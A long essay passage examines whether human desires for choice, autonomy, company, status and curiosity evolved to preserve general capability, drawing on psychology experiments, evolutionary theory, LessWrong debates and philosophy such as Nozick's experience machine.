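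Distrust of algorithms is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people also favor themselves over a partner. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe another experiment in which people bet on whether they or a partner would answer a quiz question correctly. Given what they believed about their chances, they should have bet on themselves 56% of the time, but they did so 65% of the time. Pride may explain some of that result, though it seems less likely to explain a preference for guessing about shapes.

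People also prefer having a choice when nobody else would otherwise decide for them. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people favoured options that led to a further choice over options that did not. Charles Catania reported that pigeons similarly favoured two keys over one, even when each key led to the same food.

The preference is stronger in some situations than in others. In *On the economic value of decision rights*, Meemann also found that people value the right to decide beyond its practical use, but that the extra value depends on the size of the stakes, the risk, and whether they face a gain or a loss. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues expect people to prefer delegating when a choice is unpleasant or when they don't want to feel responsible for the result.

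The participants who paid to guess gained no ability from it. They could not learn from their choices, because the second part of the experiment did not show them the results, and having less money afterwards reduced what they could do. This counts against a close match between the wish for control and actual capability, but it fits a rough rule that usually works. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that valuing choice is a heuristic. Things people choose for themselves usually suit them better than things others choose for them, and an animal that obtains food by its own action learns how to get it again. Only the second benefit adds to what an individual can do, since the first is a better fit with preferences they already have.

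People also act as if they had control where they have none. In an experiment that the psychologist Ellen Langer published in 1975, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Some picked their own ticket, and others were handed one. When later asked how much they would sell it for, those who had picked wanted $8.67 on average and the others wanted $1.96, though every ticket had the same chance of winning. Langer called the effect an illusion of control, but some of the sellers may have been thinking about how they would feel if a ticket they had picked went on to win. If the act of choosing is enough to trigger a motive, a lottery can trigger it as well as a situation in which choosing well makes a difference.

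### Autonomy without options

The experiments on choice are also an imperfect test of autonomy. Deci and Ryan use "autonomy" to mean acting willingly, which does not require many alternatives. They complain that psychologists often confuse it with independence or individualism.

Imagine a woman who could follow any of nine careers and decides to enter a convent for life. If we treat these futures like the exits from a fork, and give each one a random value between 0 and 1 under each of her possible goals, her power falls from 0.9 to 0.5 when she takes her vows. Her autonomy need not fall, and if she believes in the life she has chosen, she may feel more autonomous than she did while deciding. If her sister has all nine careers open to her but takes one only because she dreads their father's disapproval, the sister has more power but less autonomy.

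Rewards produce the same mismatch in experiments. If an experimenter offers to pay someone who enjoys puzzles for each one they solve, the offer can't reduce the person's attainable utility, because they can still solve the puzzles and refuse the money. Yet Deci and Ryan report that paying people for an activity left them less interested in it, once the payments stopped, than they had been originally. Threats, deadlines and surveillance had similar effects. An analysis of 128 studies found that tangible rewards reduced interest when people had to do something to earn them. Deci and Ryan acknowledge that the finding remained controversial. An earlier analysis by Robert Eisenberger and Judy Cameron had dismissed it as largely a myth, though Deci and his colleagues considered its methods badly flawed.

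If people wanted autonomy for the options it gave them, an extra option should not put them off. The hypothesis could still explain why it does if feeling pressured is a proxy for losing options later. Someone who controls a person's rewards can often control what that person does next, so resisting such influence might have preserved our ancestors' options over the long run. If so, a reward should do less harm when no person provides it. A payment from an employer might spoil a favourite walk, but finding ripe berries at the end of it should not.

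Deci and Ryan say that autonomy serves to coordinate a person's other needs. This is useful even to someone whose needs are fixed. It would help them decide between sleep, work and friends even if the number of things they could do stayed the same. Power mostly leaves this benefit out, because it is averaged over goals the person may never have. Autonomy, one of the motives in Sotala's original suggestion, therefore fits the formal version of general capability less well than it first appears to.

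### How do we know that these are needs?

Deci and Ryan call autonomy and competence needs, which is a stronger claim than saying that people want them. They mean that people do badly when a need goes unmet, whether or not they consciously value it. They compare a psychological need to a plant's need for water, which we can recognise by seeing what happens to the plant without it. By that test, many strong desires are not needs. The wish for wealth or fame, for example, may be a substitute that people develop when their needs go unmet.

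This makes the theory hard to test by looking at what people want. Deci and Ryan think an unusually strong desire for control is probably a sign that a person's needs were frustrated in the past. Someone who shows little interest in control may have had those needs satisfied, or may have given up. Since nearly any strength of desire fits the theory, the evidence has to come from how people fare, which researchers usually measure by asking them. People who report feeling capable and free also report feeling well, but cheerfulness alone might lead someone to report all three.

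Some of the evidence doesn't rely on self-report. In the reward experiments, researchers changed the conditions and recorded the effect on people's behaviour. Deci and Ryan also describe a study of teenagers that used assessments of their mothers by the teenagers, the mothers themselves and clinical interviewers. Teenagers with colder or more controlling mothers gave more importance to becoming rich, whichever source the researchers used. Observers had also rated the mothers when the children were four, and coldness and rigidity at that time predicted the teenagers' interest in money more than ten years later. This answers part of the objection about self-report, but it doesn't show that unmet needs caused the interest in money, because families also share genes and circumstances.

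Self-report also makes the claim about general capability harder to test. Praise makes people more interested in a task, and Deci and Ryan cite an experiment suggesting that this happens because they feel more competent. Praise has this effect only when people feel responsible for having done well, so they seem to want evidence of their own skill, not just praise. But a questionnaire about feeling competent doesn't show whether that evidence was accurate.

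Another objection is that a need for autonomy might be a Western ideal presented as human nature, since communities disagree about which skills are worth having and how far people should decide things for themselves. Deci and Ryan answer that people can satisfy the same need in different ways. A son who takes over the family farm because he shares his parents' sense of duty is acting autonomously, even if he never considered another occupation. They expect people in every culture to do worse when they feel controlled. This answer makes the theory more plausible as an account of human nature, but it also makes autonomy harder to observe. Another son might run the neighbouring farm in the same way because he feels he has no choice, and the easiest way to tell the two apart is to ask them.

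## Is the need for other people about ability at all?

Of the motives in Sotala's suggestion, relatedness is the hardest to explain by general capability, because attachment can greatly reduce what someone can do as well as add to it. A person with friends can usually do more than the same person without them. But people also love infants who can do nothing for them, and mourn relatives whose care had taken up most of their time.

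### What other people add

Deci and Ryan think relatedness grew out of parental care. Primates already looked after their young for years and exchanged favours. Once early humans depended on hunting and foraging, selection favoured those who also cared about group members outside the family, because a close group could share food, divide the work and protect its members. People who feel they belong to a group also adopt its values and knowledge more readily.

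This last benefit may matter most for general capability. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of bitter cassava, a root that contains cyanide. In the Colombian Amazon, people scrape, grate and wash it, then leave the pulp for two days before baking it. Boiling the root would remove most of the bitterness and prevent immediate illness, but would leave enough cyanide to poison people slowly over many years. Someone experimenting alone would probably settle for boiling, while someone who trusts their elders and copies every step gets a safe staple food without knowing why it is safe.

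*Social Baseline Theory*, by the psychologists Lane Beckes and James Coan, proposes that humans are adapted mainly to an environment full of other people. A later paper with the same main title, *Social Baseline Theory* (2015), comes close to the hypothesis about general capability when it argues that relationships reduce risk and the effort people need to meet "a variety of goals". *Loneliness, Social Integration and Consumption of Sugar-Containing Beverages* describes two ways this could work. In any group, many people can watch for danger, so each member can be less vigilant. Partners, relatives and close friends can also rely on each other, which saves them effort.

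Some of the savings are easy to measure. Gross and Medina-DeVilliers (2020), in *Cognitive Processes Unfold in a Social Context*, cite an experiment in which Chilean rats huddling in the cold in groups of three or five had a metabolic rate almost half that of rats kept alone. When people expecting a mild electric shock held a partner's hand, brain scans showed less activity in areas associated with regulating emotion. Gross and Medina-DeVilliers infer that company is the normal condition and that being alone requires extra mental work, though the scans are also consistent with hand-holding simply being comforting.

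They also cite a study of how people judge the steepness of hills, which they generally overestimate by a lot. Participants who imagined a supportive person judged the slopes to be less steep than those who imagined someone negative. An imagined person can't help with the climb, so if the result is reliable, participants were responding to a feeling of support that had no effect on their ability.

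Experiments on memory measure ability more directly. A group remembers more than one person does, but less than the same number of people would if they worked separately and pooled their answers. This shortfall is smaller among friends than among strangers. So working together can increase what people achieve as a group while making each of them slightly worse at the task.

### Loneliness as a warning

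In 1995 the psychologists Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary argued that people have a basic need to belong, which they satisfy through frequent, pleasant contact with a few people who care about them over the long term. John Cacioppo, a neuroscientist, later proposed that loneliness evolved to warn people when this need is unmet. Loneliness hurts, as hunger does, and so pushes people to repair their relationships or find new ones.

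*This too shall pass?* explains that, in this theory, loneliness can also make people withdraw. Someone without allies has nobody to protect them from a hostile stranger, so approaching people indiscriminately could be dangerous. That is plausible, but a theory that allows for both approach and withdrawal needs to specify when to expect each.

In *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger*, Tomova and colleagues (2020) tested the comparison with hunger. Forty healthy adults with active social lives spent ten hours alone, without email, social media or fiction. On another day they went ten hours without food. After each session, the researchers scanned the participants' brains while they looked at pictures of their favourite foods, their favourite social activities and flowers.

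Thirty-six of the 40 felt lonelier after the day alone. Their average craving for company was 66 on a scale up to 100, compared with 80 for food after fasting, and the craving for company varied more from person to person. *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation* similarly reports that going without food affected hunger almost twice as strongly as isolation affected loneliness.

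The brain scans provide weaker evidence for the comparison. Tomova and colleagues focused on a part of the midbrain that is active when people crave food or drugs. When they defined this region by its anatomy, it responded more to food after fasting than after isolation, but its response to social pictures did not differ significantly between the two days. They found a stronger response to social pictures after isolation than after fasting only when they selected the spots in each person's midbrain that had responded most to reward and novelty in a separate task. Even in those spots, the response to social pictures after isolation was not significantly higher than on an ordinary day.

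They also trained a computer program to tell food from flowers using brain scans recorded after fasting. With scans recorded after isolation, the program correctly told social pictures from flowers 54.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But it did about as well, at 53.4%, with scans from the ordinary day. The experiment is convincing evidence that people miss company within hours, but less convincing evidence that the brain treats company like food.

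The motive is probably at least partly innate, since mice show something similar. According to *Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Represent the Experience of Social Isolation*, when a mouse first meets another mouse, certain dopamine-producing cells respond more strongly if it has been isolated than if it lives in a group. Switching these cells on made mice more inclined to seek company.

The human experiment bears on the tracking claim mainly because the volunteers had lost so little. They knew the isolation would end that evening, and they had as many friends to call on afterwards as before. The number of people in a volunteer's social network, a rough measure of available help, did not predict how strongly they reacted. Loneliness seems to respond to a lack of contact, which in a small band of foragers would usually have meant a lack of help as well. The ban on fiction makes sense for the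 same reason, since a character in a novel can provide some of the feeling of company but no practical help, as an AI companion might too.

People who were already somewhat lonely before the experiment craved company less after the ten hours, and their midbrains responded less to the social pictures. *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss* takes this as evidence that the response changes when isolation becomes chronic. *Beyond clinical risk* goes further, describing the response as absent in severely lonely people. But Tomova and colleagues chose volunteers with active social lives, and the loneliest scored only 47 out of 80 on a standard questionnaire, so the study could not have shown what happens in severe loneliness. If the craving does fade over time, though, the people who most need new allies would feel less of it.

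### Isolation and early death

People with few social ties tend to die earlier. *Beyond clinical risk* cites an analysis of 148 studies with 308,849 participants, in which those with stronger relationships had 50% higher odds of survival. For example, if 70% of people with weak ties survived a given period, about 78% of those with strong ties would.

*Loneliness, social isolation, and living alone* combined 86 studies that followed older adults over time. At any given moment, the risk of death was 35% higher for socially isolated people and 14% higher for lonely people. *Loneliness without an epidemic* summarises another analysis, of 90 studies and about 2.2 million people, which found almost the same figures, 32% and 14%. For loneliness alone, *Association of loneliness with all-cause mortality* (Rico-Uribe, Caballero and colleagues, 2018) found a larger difference of 22% across 35 articles.

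All of these are correlations. Illness can keep people at home and wear out their friendships, so some people may be isolated because they are already dying. The analyses also disagree about cancer deaths. The one restricted to older adults found no substantial link, while the one with 2.2 million people found a 24% higher risk among the isolated. Naito, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Social isolation as a risk factor for all-cause mortality*, point out that researchers measure isolation in different ways, which makes the size of any effect uncertain.

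If the link is causal, it would help explain why selection favoured sociable people, but it would not give us a reason to call the benefit general capability. Survival is a specific benefit, which food and warmth also provide. Judging by the figures, having few ties also seems more dangerous than feeling lonely. That would be unsurprising if loneliness is a usually reliable but imperfect proxy for a lack of help.

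### Kin, mates and allies

Family love has a well-known explanation that doesn't mention ability. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that selection can favour helping a relative when

r · b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, b is the number the relative gains, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is 1/2, and for first cousins it is 1/8. Help that leaves someone with one fewer child can therefore spread if it gives a sibling more than two extra children, or a cousin more than eight. The helper's ability to achieve other goals matters only if it affects one of these numbers.

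Romantic love also looks more specialised than a wish for capable helpers. It usually focuses on one person, and jealousy leads people to drive away others who might have been useful to the couple. This makes sense if romantic love evolved to help people find a mate and raise children together.

Friendship between unrelated people fits the general-capability explanation best, because friends can help with almost anything. But even friendship involves more than having useful contacts. People sometimes seek company to become rich or famous, and Deci and Ryan don't count this as satisfying the need for relatedness. Someone who knows 500 influential people and is close to none of them could be powerful and still lonely.

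Close friends also seem to keep less track of what they owe each other. Cosmides found that people reason more accurately about "if-then" rules when the rule concerns a social exchange in which someone might cheat. Deci and Ryan cite later work suggesting that this reasoning matters less the closer people feel to the other person. If friendship were mainly a way of trading help, we might expect people to watch their closest friends carefully for cheating, since they give those friends the most help.

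People also separate company from competence when they classify their motives. In *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives*, Talevich, Read and colleagues (2017) grouped 161 motives by how similar people judged them to be. Family and social relating formed two separate clusters, and mastery and competence formed a third. These clusters show how people think about their motives, which may have little to do with why the motives evolved. Still, they are a reason not to assume that "relatedness" is a single motive with a single function, and they bear on the wider dispute over whether human motives are broad or specialised.

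### When attachment lowers ability

Hamilton's rule easily explains why parents make sacrifices for their children, which is hard to explain by the parents' own capability. Loyalty to friends is a less clear case, because an act that reduces someone's ability can be part of an arrangement that increases it.

Suppose two foragers each have a one-in-ten chance of a bad year, and the chances are independent. In a good year a forager's power is 0.8, and in a bad year it falls to 0.1. Without help, each has an average power of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.73. Now suppose they agree that whoever is having a good year will help the other. Helping lowers the helper's power to 0.7 and raises the other's to 0.5, and if both have a bad year neither can help. The average for each becomes

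0.81 × 0.8 + 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.757

Each forager is better off with the agreement, even though helping makes the helper less capable that year. But a forager who cared only about power would break the agreement as soon as the other needed help, unless losing future help or getting a bad reputation would reduce their power more than helping would. Affection could solve this problem, which Tooby and Cosmides compare to a banker's reluctance to lend to the people who most need money. Someone who is badly injured is unlikely to return the help, so they benefit from having friends who value them in particular and don't calculate what they will get back.

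This explains why loyalty might evolve to be stronger than any single calculation of benefit would justify. It explains less easily why people stay loyal when repayment has become impossible, as when a man visits a friend with advanced dementia every week for years. A defender can say that the feeling evolved when most injured friends recovered, and that it persists where they don't. That answer is consistent with the claim about selection, but the man's attachment no longer depends on anything his friend could do for him.

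Grief is a similar case. *Social Baseline Theory* (2015) describes people who lose a partner as having to redefine themselves as independent and face more risk and effort alone. That may explain some of a widow's distress if her husband had managed the money and done the driving. But a woman who has nursed her husband for eight years may be able to do far more after his death and still be devastated. Parents also grieve when a newborn dies, though the baby could not have helped them for many years.

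Grief doesn't usually help people replace what they have lost, either. It can leave them unable to work or eat properly for weeks. One common explanation is that grief is a harmful side effect of attachment. Distress makes a child or a partner search for someone who has wandered off. This is useful when that person can be found, but the distress continues for a time even when they can't. This explanation requires only that people benefit in some way from staying with those they are attached to.

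### Whose ability?

The hypothesis might still hold in these cases if the ability that matters is the group's. Soldiers who die holding a bridge lose all their own power, but their town may keep its freedom to do many things. Deci and Ryan suggest that relatedness may have helped groups survive as well as individuals. But selection between groups can explain loyalty that harms the loyal person only if loyal groups outdo others by enough to offset what loyal members lose to selfish ones within the group. Biologists disagree about how often this happened in human evolution.

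A larger worry is that a defender of the hypothesis can choose whose ability counts after seeing the behaviour. If a mother gives up her career for her son, the defender can say the family gains, and if she neglects her son to protect the village, the defender can say the village gains. Unless the defender names the group in advance, no sacrifice could be evidence against the hypothesis.

A more specific version would name the group, perhaps the band of a few dozen people that foragers lived in, and predict that people become attached to whoever adds most to the range of things the band can do. The only healer should inspire more devotion than the fifth good hunter, even among people who are never ill. People should also give up about as much for a stranger's useful child as for their own. This last prediction looks false, which suggests that kinship has an effect of its own.

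Appealing to the ability of a person's genes is worse, because it makes the hypothesis trivial. Genes have no goals, and if we describe them as if they did, their only goal is to leave copies of themselves. With only one goal to average over, "general capability" just means reproductive success. Every trait that selection favoured, including the peacock's tail, would then preserve general capability.

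### When relatedness conflicts with autonomy

Deci and Ryan accept that relatedness can compete with autonomy in bad conditions, though they believe the two needs support each other in good ones. Their example is parents who show love only when a child does what they want, so that the child has to give up one need to satisfy the other. In a study they cite, children who saw their parents' love as conditional felt unloved and resentful, and came to pressure themselves to behave as their parents wished.

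A conflict like this doesn't refute the hypothesis. Hunger and fear both help an animal survive, but they conflict when food is near a predator. Two heuristics for preserving ability could conflict in the same way. For a small child, giving in may even preserve more ability than resisting, because almost everything a child can do depends on the adults who provide food and protection.

If the motives tracked capability, people should become less willing to give in to others as they grow more independent. But Deci and Ryan report that habits people develop to cope with unmet needs tend to persist in new situations where they no longer help. For example, a 45-year-old who earns a good living may still be unable to refuse a critical mother. Such compliance looks more like a rule that served a dependent child than a response to what the adult now stands to lose.

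The two needs do not always conflict when other people make a decision. Deci and Ryan describe a study by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper that varied who made the choices in an activity. Americans were most interested in the activity when they had chosen for themselves, while Asian participants were most interested when trusted members of their own group had chosen for them. Both groups were least interested when someone distant or untrusted had decided. The result fits Deci and Ryan's view that people can satisfy the same need for autonomy in different ways. It also suggests that trust affects whether people experience giving up control as a loss, even when they are left with the same number of decisions.

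### Does status lead to power, or power to status?

Being close to people differs from being admired by them, but a wish to be liked could contribute to both. People interested in AI alignment have argued on LessWrong and related forums over whether the drive for status is basic or derives from a drive for power. In *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, Eli Tyre observes that the signs of status vary enormously between cultures. Yet people reliably learn to recognise them, and may spend decades pursuing prestige in careers that did not exist when humans evolved.

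One comment on the post describes Jacob Cannell's view that status is a proxy for empowerment, meaning influence over the future. Cannell argues that children discover how much their lives depend on what their parents believe and want. The children then try to influence those beliefs, much as they earlier learned to control their own limbs. On this view, the desire for status grows out of a general desire for control rather than a separate instinct.

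Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks evolution gave people a drive for status and that they want power largely because of it. He suggests that an important part of this drive is that people find it rewarding to believe that others like them. A boy might want to sit with the popular children at lunch, and at dinner dream of becoming a film star, without any concept of "status" that connects the two.

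Byrnes also argues that some people care much more about status than others, and that this seems to depend partly on their genes. If people wanted status only because they had learned that it was useful, these inherited differences would be surprising. But heritability doesn't settle the question because, as Cannell replies, genes could affect status-seeking indirectly, for example by making someone more interested in control and less curious about the world.

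Other evidence suggests that neither drive fully explains the other. Neither the people who paid to make their own guesses about coloured shapes nor the babies who kicked to move a mobile had anyone to impress, so some desire for control seems independent of status, though wanting to control a mobile is very different from wanting power over other people. Conversely, a commenter on Tyre's post mentions people who feel connected to Taylor Swift or LeBron James, or who work hard to improve a video game character, though they get little practical benefit from it.

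Another commenter objects that status can explain almost any choice after the fact. A man gains standing among his friends if he spends the evening with them, or at the office if he works late. Someone replies that the idea still rules out the many choices that would lower his status or leave it unchanged. But friends and a promotion would also increase his influence, so watching what he does won't show whether he wants status or influence.

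An experiment could separate the desire for power from the desire for status by offering people either secret control over how a group spends its money or a public honour that carries no control. If people want power mainly for the status it brings, secret control should have little appeal. If they want status mainly for the power it brings, they should lose interest in the honour once they understand it will never give them influence.

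## If a motive evolved as a proxy, is it still valued for its own sake?

Someone who treasures an honour that carries no influence must want it for some other reason, even if people evolved to seek honours because admired people used to gain power over others. Similarly, if selection favoured curiosity, boredom and the three needs that Deci and Ryan describe (autonomy, competence and relatedness) because they preserved general capability, that would explain why humans have these motives. It wouldn't establish the value claim, which is that capability is what people ultimately want.

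### Why the function need not be the goal

Tooby and Cosmides gave a standard reason for separating goals from functions. They wrote that organisms are "adaptation-executers" and not "fitness-maximizers". In a passage quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, they explain that natural selection cannot adjust an individual's behaviour to suit a particular situation. Selection can only favour mechanisms that did well on average in earlier generations, and each individual then acts on whatever it inherited. According to the wiki, if human taste aimed at fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. In an essay on Read the Sequences, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same argument about chocolate, which hunter-gatherers did not have.

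One could object that people may pursue capability in the same sense that a chess program tries to win, even though the program only executes instructions. We can test this by changing the circumstances. A chess program still searches for winning moves in a position nobody has played before, whereas a taste for sugar doesn't become a taste for vitamins in a supermarket. Curiosity and the desire for control often behave like the taste for sugar. People accepted pain to learn the result of a coin flip early, and turned down good advice so that they could guess for themselves, though neither choice increased what they could do.

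Another problem with inferring value from function is that it would make descendants, not capability, what people ultimately want. Selection favoured capability only when it led to more surviving descendants, so capability would be a means to that end, just like friendship or curiosity. Anyone who uses evolution to argue that people ultimately want capability has to explain why the inference should stop at capability.

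An "evolved heuristic" can therefore also be a terminal value, something wanted for its own sake. For example, the simulated agents in the boxes world pursued the reward for opening boxes, not the meals that had made it the best reward. Yudkowsky thinks people now value novelty for its own sake, whatever it did for their ancestors.

### When a means becomes an end

A motive can also outlive its original purpose within a single lifetime. *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (Allport, 1937) argues that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but can then continue without them, leaving a tie that is "historical, not functional". A sailor who first went to sea to earn a living may still long for it after becoming a wealthy banker. A student may choose a subject because the classes are at a convenient hour and then stay absorbed in it for life. A good workman can't bring himself to do a careless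 job, even when it would pay better.

Allport also cited experiments on rats. Some rats that had learned a habit when hungry kept performing it when full. Others kept taking a long route for a while after learning a shorter one. In a third experiment, a researcher irritated rats' ears with collodion, a liquid that dries to a film. A month after the experiment began, a microscope showed no trace of irritation, but the rats were still cleaning their ears unusually often.

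These experiments show that behaviour can outlast its cause, which is different from valuing something for its own sake. Allport counts phobias, tics and stammering as examples of functional autonomy, and most people with these conditions would like to be rid of them. A better example is the student, who wants to continue and would be unhappy without the subject. But an activity that no longer serves its first purpose may serve another. Deci and Ryan could say that the workman's high standards still satisfy his need for competence, though they no longer earn him money.

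William McDougall, another psychologist, had objected to an earlier version of the theory. He argued that if practice turned means into ends, people should be keenest to use the skills they have practised most, yet adults rarely get dressed for the pleasure of it. Allport replied that a skill is attractive in itself only until it is mastered. A small child will walk for the sake of walking, and a learner is eager to drive, but once either skill becomes automatic it mostly serves other purposes. Art and science can hold someone's interest for a lifetime because nobody fully masters them. This resembles the later theory that curiosity responds to learning progress. It also suggests how people could keep valuing competence after losing interest in any particular skill.

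A motive doesn't need an evolutionary function to become a terminal value. Allport allowed that curiosity and the liking for company might be acquired. If they are, the selection claim is false for both, but people could still want knowledge and company for their own sake.

### Can learning the function change what we value?

A motive's function may still matter to someone deciding which desires to act on. For example, a woman who has always treated her craving for sweets as a sign of what her body needs might stop trusting it when she learns that it evolved where sugar was scarce. She would change her mind because she already wants to be healthy and was wrong about how the craving helped. A father who learns that parental love evolved because it helped children survive has no similar reason to love his daughter less, since he never loved her as a way of spreading his genes.

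The same is true of motives that might preserve capability. Someone who wants to be better informed, and reads the news for three hours a day because it feels like learning, might cut back after finding out that curiosity responds to novelty even when the information is useless. A retired chess player who simply wants to play chess may carry on happily, knowing that it doesn't help with anything else.

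The economist Robin Hanson has described two extreme attitudes people could take to their origins. They could embrace every accident that shaped their desires, or they could identify with natural selection and treat any desire that won't help their descendants as an error. *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* (2023), a blog post that quotes Hanson, leans somewhat towards the second attitude. It argues that most human values are instrumental, meaning that people want things for what they lead to. A desire for their own empowerment would largely explain why people want wealth, prestige, safety and health, and the post suggests that people exaggerate how many of their goals they value for their own sake.

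Introspection is a poor guide here, because people who want a promotion may not know whether they want the power, the admiration or the money. But people can have a useful desire without having it because it is useful. The post mentions sex, which evolved as a way to spread genes and which people often treat as an end. It also reserves the label "instrumental" mainly for values that humans don't share with other species. By that standard, several of our motives could be terminal, since monkeys will work for a view out of a window, isolated mice seek company, and caged mink show something like boredom.

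### Evolutionary debunking arguments

Some philosophers think evolution threatens our values more deeply. Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good independently of anyone's attitudes to them. Selection has strongly influenced what humans consider good, so a realist has to explain how that influence relates to what really is good.

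If the selection pressures that shaped our value judgements are unrelated to the truth about value, our judgements could be right only by a remarkable coincidence. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. If they are related, the realist has to say that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp the truth about value. Street thinks a better scientific explanation is that judgements such as "I should look after my children" spread because people who made them left more descendants, and would have spread whether or not they were true.

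We can apply the argument to the belief that knowledge is good in itself. If people hold that belief because curious ancestors were better prepared for new problems, they would probably hold it even if knowledge had no value of its own. A realist might then become less confident that knowledge has such value. But this is no reason to decide that capability is the real good instead, because a belief in the value of capability would presumably have helped our ancestors too and is open to the same doubt.

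Street's solution is to give up realism about value. If what is valuable depends on people's attitudes, someone who cares deeply about friendship isn't mistaken about an independent fact, and the evolutionary origin of the attitude is much less of a threat. Even if Street is wrong, the debunking argument challenges the claim that friendship is objectively good, not the psychological fact that people value friendship for its own sake.

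Realists have offered several replies. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) defends the view that moral attitudes evolved to track moral facts, and argues that the three main objections to it fail. David Enoch suggests that survival is at least somewhat good, so a process that led our ancestors to value what helped them survive would have led them to value roughly the right things. The same argument could be made about general capability, but it would have to assume that capability is good, so it couldn't establish that it is.

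Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, adds that people can't easily use these arguments against only the values they dislike. Selection has shaped our attitudes to happiness as well as our desire for status, so someone who dismisses the desire for status as a relic of life in small bands would need to explain why they remain confident that happiness is good. Kahane also points out that debunking arguments assume there are objective truths about value for our beliefs to miss, which many people who use them overlook.

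### Ability as a good in itself

Other philosophers defend the importance of ability without appealing to its evolutionary role. Perfectionists believe that a good life consists in developing and using certain human capacities. Thomas Hurka counts physical ability, knowledge and the rational pursuit of one's aims among these. On this view, understanding a difficult proof makes a person's life better even if they don't enjoy it and never use it.

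Perfectionism, however, values using abilities more than having options. Hurka has argued that achieving something difficult is worthwhile even when the goal is trivial, as in a game. A golfer who gives up nearly everything else to become excellent could do well by this standard and still end up with fewer options.

The economist Amartya Sen's capability approach is closer to the formal idea of power. Sen judges how well off people are partly by what they are really able to do and be. Someone on a religious fast and someone who has no food may be equally undernourished, but only the person who is fasting could choose to eat. Sen thinks this freedom can matter in itself, in addition to what people do with it. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including being able to form attachments, to play and to plan one's own life.

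Capability in this sense still differs from power. Sen is concerned with options that people have reason to value, so forty settings on a prisoner's lamp would count for little. Power is an average over many goals, so a large gain for some goals can offset a loss for others. Nussbaum denies that her central capabilities can offset one another in this way, so in her view better career prospects would not make up for being unable to have friends.

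Sen, Nussbaum and Hurka also make claims about what is good for people or what a society owes them. Those claims could be true even if most people cared only about how they felt, so they can't establish the value claim, which is about what people in fact want.

### Being competent and loved, or feeling so

In *The Experience Machine*, Robert Nozick (1974) used a thought experiment to test whether people care about anything other than their experiences. He imagined a machine that could make you feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would believe it was all really happening. Nozick thought people would refuse to spend their lives like this because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it.

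In a later book, Nozick described a more ordinary kind of deception. A person feels happy and successful, but critics only pretend to admire their work, their partner is secretly unfaithful, and their children detest them. Few of us would want such a life for our children, however good it felt.

Someone in Nozick's experience machine feels competent and loved but can do almost nothing, so people who refuse to enter it might be trying to keep their general capability. Two of his other imaginary machines suggest that they also want something else. A "transformation machine" could turn you into whatever sort of person you wanted to be. Nozick was sure that you still wouldn't want to enter the experience machine afterwards, where your new qualities would have no use. A "result machine" would produce any result in the world that you could have produced yourself. Anyone who wanted ability only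 for what it achieves should welcome this machine, but Nozick found it disturbing because it would live our lives for us.

Nozick relied on readers to share these reactions, and researchers have since tested some of them. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the scenario by asking students to imagine they were already in a machine and could leave. Dan Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave students the original scenario and several variations. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, and Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, used online surveys.

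| Study | The choice | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, students | Enter Nozick's machine or stay in reality | 16% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or wake up in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or wake up as a millionaire in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers, students | Advise a stranger who has spent half his life in a machine and was happier there | 55% |
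| Rowland | Advise a similar stranger who would be equally happy either way | 10% |
| Weijers, online | Enter a machine or stay in reality | 42% |
| Weijers, online | The same, after family and friends have entered their own machines | 68% |

De Brigard concluded that people prefer whatever life they already have, which is known as status quo bias. If they cared most about contact with reality, nearly everyone should have left the machine for a comfortable life in Monaco. Choosing to stay rather than go to prison is much weaker evidence of bias, since anyone might prefer a pleasant illusion to prison, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* uses the prison result as its main example. Each group had only about 24 students, so the true figure for Monaco could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

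Weijers tried to remove status quo bias by asking about a stranger called Boris, who had moved between reality and a machine all his life without knowing it. Support for the machine was about 40 percentage points higher than in Nozick's scenario. In comparisons of intermediate versions, removing the status quo accounted for only 12 of those points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for another 12, and removing details that Weijers considered irrelevant for the other 16. So status quo bias probably explains some of the reluctance to enter the machine, but not most of it.

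Boris would also have had a far more enjoyable life in the machine. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose reality for him. Many of those who recommended the machine in the earlier study may therefore have cared about reality but valued the extra pleasure more. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland didn't let people answer that the lives were equally good. This is a flaw, but indifferent people should have split roughly evenly between the options, and only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference. A more serious limitation is that when happiness is equal, even a very slight preference for reality decides the answer. Some people may also have favoured the real life because it could benefit others, despite being told to consider only what was best for Boris.

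Misunderstandings affect the answers too. About a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that conflicted with the scenario, such as a worry that the machine would break down. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr found evidence that philosophers' training doesn't protect them from such biases. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality in Löhr's study had rejected or embellished part of the scenario, compared with 39% of other people.

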